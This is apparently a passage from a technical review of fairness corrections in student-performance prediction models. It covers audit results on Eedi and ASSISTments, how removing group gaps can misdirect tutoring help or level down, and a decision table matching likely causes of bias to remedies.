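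The audit was repeated on Eedi with five divisions of the same school classes. The estimated increase in Brier score was between 0.018 and 0.023, and the measured increase was between 0.017 and 0.027. Each measured value fell within its interval, but the intervals were one to two times as wide as the estimates. In one of the five runs, the correction overshot and reversed about a fifth of the gap. The audit can therefore give only a rough estimate of how much a correction will increase the Brier score.

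On ASSISTments, the audit abstained every time because the group model did not work in new schools. In one run, applying the correction anyway would have raised the Brier score by 0.26. That increase alone is larger than the 0.25 score from always predicting 0.5.

### Misdirected help and levelling down

When the removal erases a real gap from a model's predictions, the extra error comes from overestimating the group that is behind and underestimating the other. Suppose one group answers 50% of questions correctly on average and the other 60%, and a tutor offers help when the predicted chance of success is below 45%. If predictions within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, 37% of the first group and 16% of the second get help. If the removal moves both groups' average prediction to 55% without changing the spread, 25% of each group gets help. The predictions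 look fairer, but the share of the first group that gets help has fallen by about a third.

A tutor may also give these students exercises that are too hard or stop their practice too early. Hounzinhin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the gap in the prediction and applying the fairness requirement to the rule that decides who gets help.

That rule can still level down, narrowing a gap at the expense of one group, as the researchers showed with a simulated tutor. When they forced its forecast of the gap in an artificial disparity score to zero, that gap narrowed in all 24 settings where group membership affected learning, but in 23 of them one group ended up knowing less. In the main setting, the gap in knowledge grew from 0.19 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

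The remedy was to target knowledge directly and set a floor for each group, which ruled out any plan that lowered either group's predicted average. The knowledge gap then narrowed by 0.10 to 0.18 and neither group's average fell, but the tutor gave 9% to 14% more help. Without floors, the gap narrowed as much with no additional help, but the leading group's average fell by 0.05 to 0.09. Giving extra help to the trailing group worked about as well as the floors or better.

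Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that the extra help is necessary in the simple case where each unit of help has the same effect in both groups. Moving a fixed amount of help between the groups then cannot narrow the predicted gap without lowering one group's average. All of these results come from a simulator the researchers built, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real students.

### Decision table

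The table assumes that the auditor has already identified a likely cause. "Attribute" in the last two columns means each person's group label.

| Likely cause | Remedy | Labels needed for fitting | Attribute needed at decision time? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Outcome and attribute | Yes | May be illegal; more false alarms in the group with the lowered threshold |
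| Shared threshold, attribute unavailable | Lower threshold for everyone | Outcome | No | More false alarms in every group; most of the gap remains |
| Removal with different base rates | TC-LEACE | Outcome and attribute | No | Nonlinear probes still succeed; untested on demographic gaps |
| Removal that did more harm than good | Restore the direction | None, apart from retraining the head | No | The original gap or shortcut returns |
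| More hard cases in one group | More training data on hard cases | Outcome and type of case | No | Narrows the gap but may not close it |
| Too little data for one group | More records, or more weight on existing ones | Outcome and attribute | No | Diminishing returns |
| Wrong outcome labels | Relabel, then retrain | Corrected outcomes | No | Takes specialists' time; they may share the original bias |
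| Different relation between embedding and outcome | Separate weights or heads | Outcome and attribute | Yes | May be illegal; less data for each group |
| Nonlinear head uses the attribute | Nonlinear removal, or a linear head | Attribute; also outcome for removal within outcomes | No | Lost accuracy; some gaps may widen |
| Other inputs carry a group signal that has to go | Correct the output | Attribute, and outcome to measure the cost | No | Costs at least p₀p₁Δ²/R² with the best predictor; can hide real need |
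| Real difference in need | Keep the predicted gap and direct extra help | Outcome, and attribute to check each group | Only if the rule targets groups | Needs additional resources |
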